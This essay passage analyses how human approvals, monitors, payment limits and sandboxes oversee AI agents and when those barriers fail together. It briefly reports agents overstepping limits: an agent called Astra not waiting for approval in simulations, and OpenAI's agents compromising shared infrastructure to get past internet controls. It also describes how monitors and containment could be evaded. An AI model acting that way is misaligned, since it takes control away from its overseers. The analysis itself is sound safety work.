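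The essay also criticises safety frameworks that ask only whether a model can complete a dangerous task by itself. One agent may earn money unaided while another needs a user to click "approve" first. If users always click, the two are about equally risky. This criticism of thresholds is fair, but it also means a level-4 certificate gives little assurance when the approver doesn't read the requests. The essay lists such rubber-stamping as an open problem.

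To determine an agent's level, evaluators would run it without help, then add human involvement until it reached a chosen success rate. The result would depend on both skill and design, because an unskilled agent that needed constant help would get a low level even if its developer had meant it to work alone. Overseers would learn more by leaving an approval request unanswered and seeing whether the agent waits. In AISI's simulations, Astra didn't always wait for a real answer.

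### The cost of too much restriction

Restrictions also stop useful work. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that safeguards can make a system less useful, and that developers vary them with the setting and the likely attacker. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and its stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research.

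OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could interrupt users' legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops. A purchasing agent built on the API could therefore halt in the middle of a harmless reconciliation.

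For approvals, a rough calculation helps. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed action is a bad one, *d* the share of bad actions the approver catches, *L* the loss from a bad action and *k* the cost of a check, including delay. The check is worth making when:

$$q\,d\,L > k$$

Suppose a check costs $15 and the clerk catches 80 per cent of bad requests. If a fraudulent change of bank details would cost $400,000, checking saves money on average as long as at least one in about 21,000 of these requests is fraudulent. If a duplicate payment costs only $500 to sort out, at least one payment in about 27 must be a duplicate for checking to save money. The company should have the clerk check every change of bank details and let most ordinary payments through unchecked.

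Unnecessary checks also weaken the necessary ones, because *d* falls as the clerk gets tired. The World Economic Forum recommends reserving human review for consequential events, rotating approvers and regularly testing them with cases whose answers are known. Restrictions that people find unreasonable may also tempt them to set approval to "always" or share a password, which would leave the company less protected than a looser rule.

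### When one cause defeats several barriers

A company with a refusing model, a payment limit and a monitoring program might think it has three independent protections. If each failed 10 per cent of the time and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together once in 1,000 attempts. But suppose there is also a probability *c* that a single cause defeats all of them. With $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ as their separate failure rates the rest of the time, the chance of total failure is:

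$$P = c + (1-c)\,p_1p_2p_3$$

If *c* is 2 per cent (an invented value), *P* is about 2.1 per cent, or 21 times the figure for unrelated failures. Adding a fourth barrier that also fails 10 per cent of the time would lower *P* only to 2.0 per cent. Cutting *c* to 0.5 per cent instead would lower *P* to 0.6 per cent, so finding the shared cause would help much more than adding another barrier.

Theft of a model's weights can weaken several barriers at once. The thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, remove its refusals, and choose its tools and budget. The main remaining limits are what the model can do and what the thief can afford. A more capable model can have a similar effect even if no one steals it. It may find flaws in the systems that contain it, write requests that a clerk is more likely to approve, and finish the task with fewer tokens.

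Sharing components also creates common causes of failure. The World Economic Forum points out that many of a company's agents may use the same underlying model, so one flaw in it could affect them all. The problem is worse if the monitoring program also uses that model, because an input that misleads the agent may also mislead its monitor. The playbook requires that no critical limit depend solely on oversight by AI.

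OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Its November policy adds monitoring, disconnects the computers used for frontier training from the internet, and has OpenAI's strongest models try to break out. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, describes a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having a working off switch. It should help when an agent has interfered with its own project, but it would help less if the agent had compromised the shared infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did in July to get past their internet controls.

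The purchasing company can look for shared causes by asking, for each pair of barriers, what single event would remove both. If the clerk who approves changes to bank details can also raise the payment limit, someone who deceives her or steals her password gets past both checks. Giving control of the limit to someone else, with a separate login at the bank, would make the two barriers more independent. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file before changing its bank details would also make them more independent, because neither the agent nor a thief with the clerk's password controls who answers.
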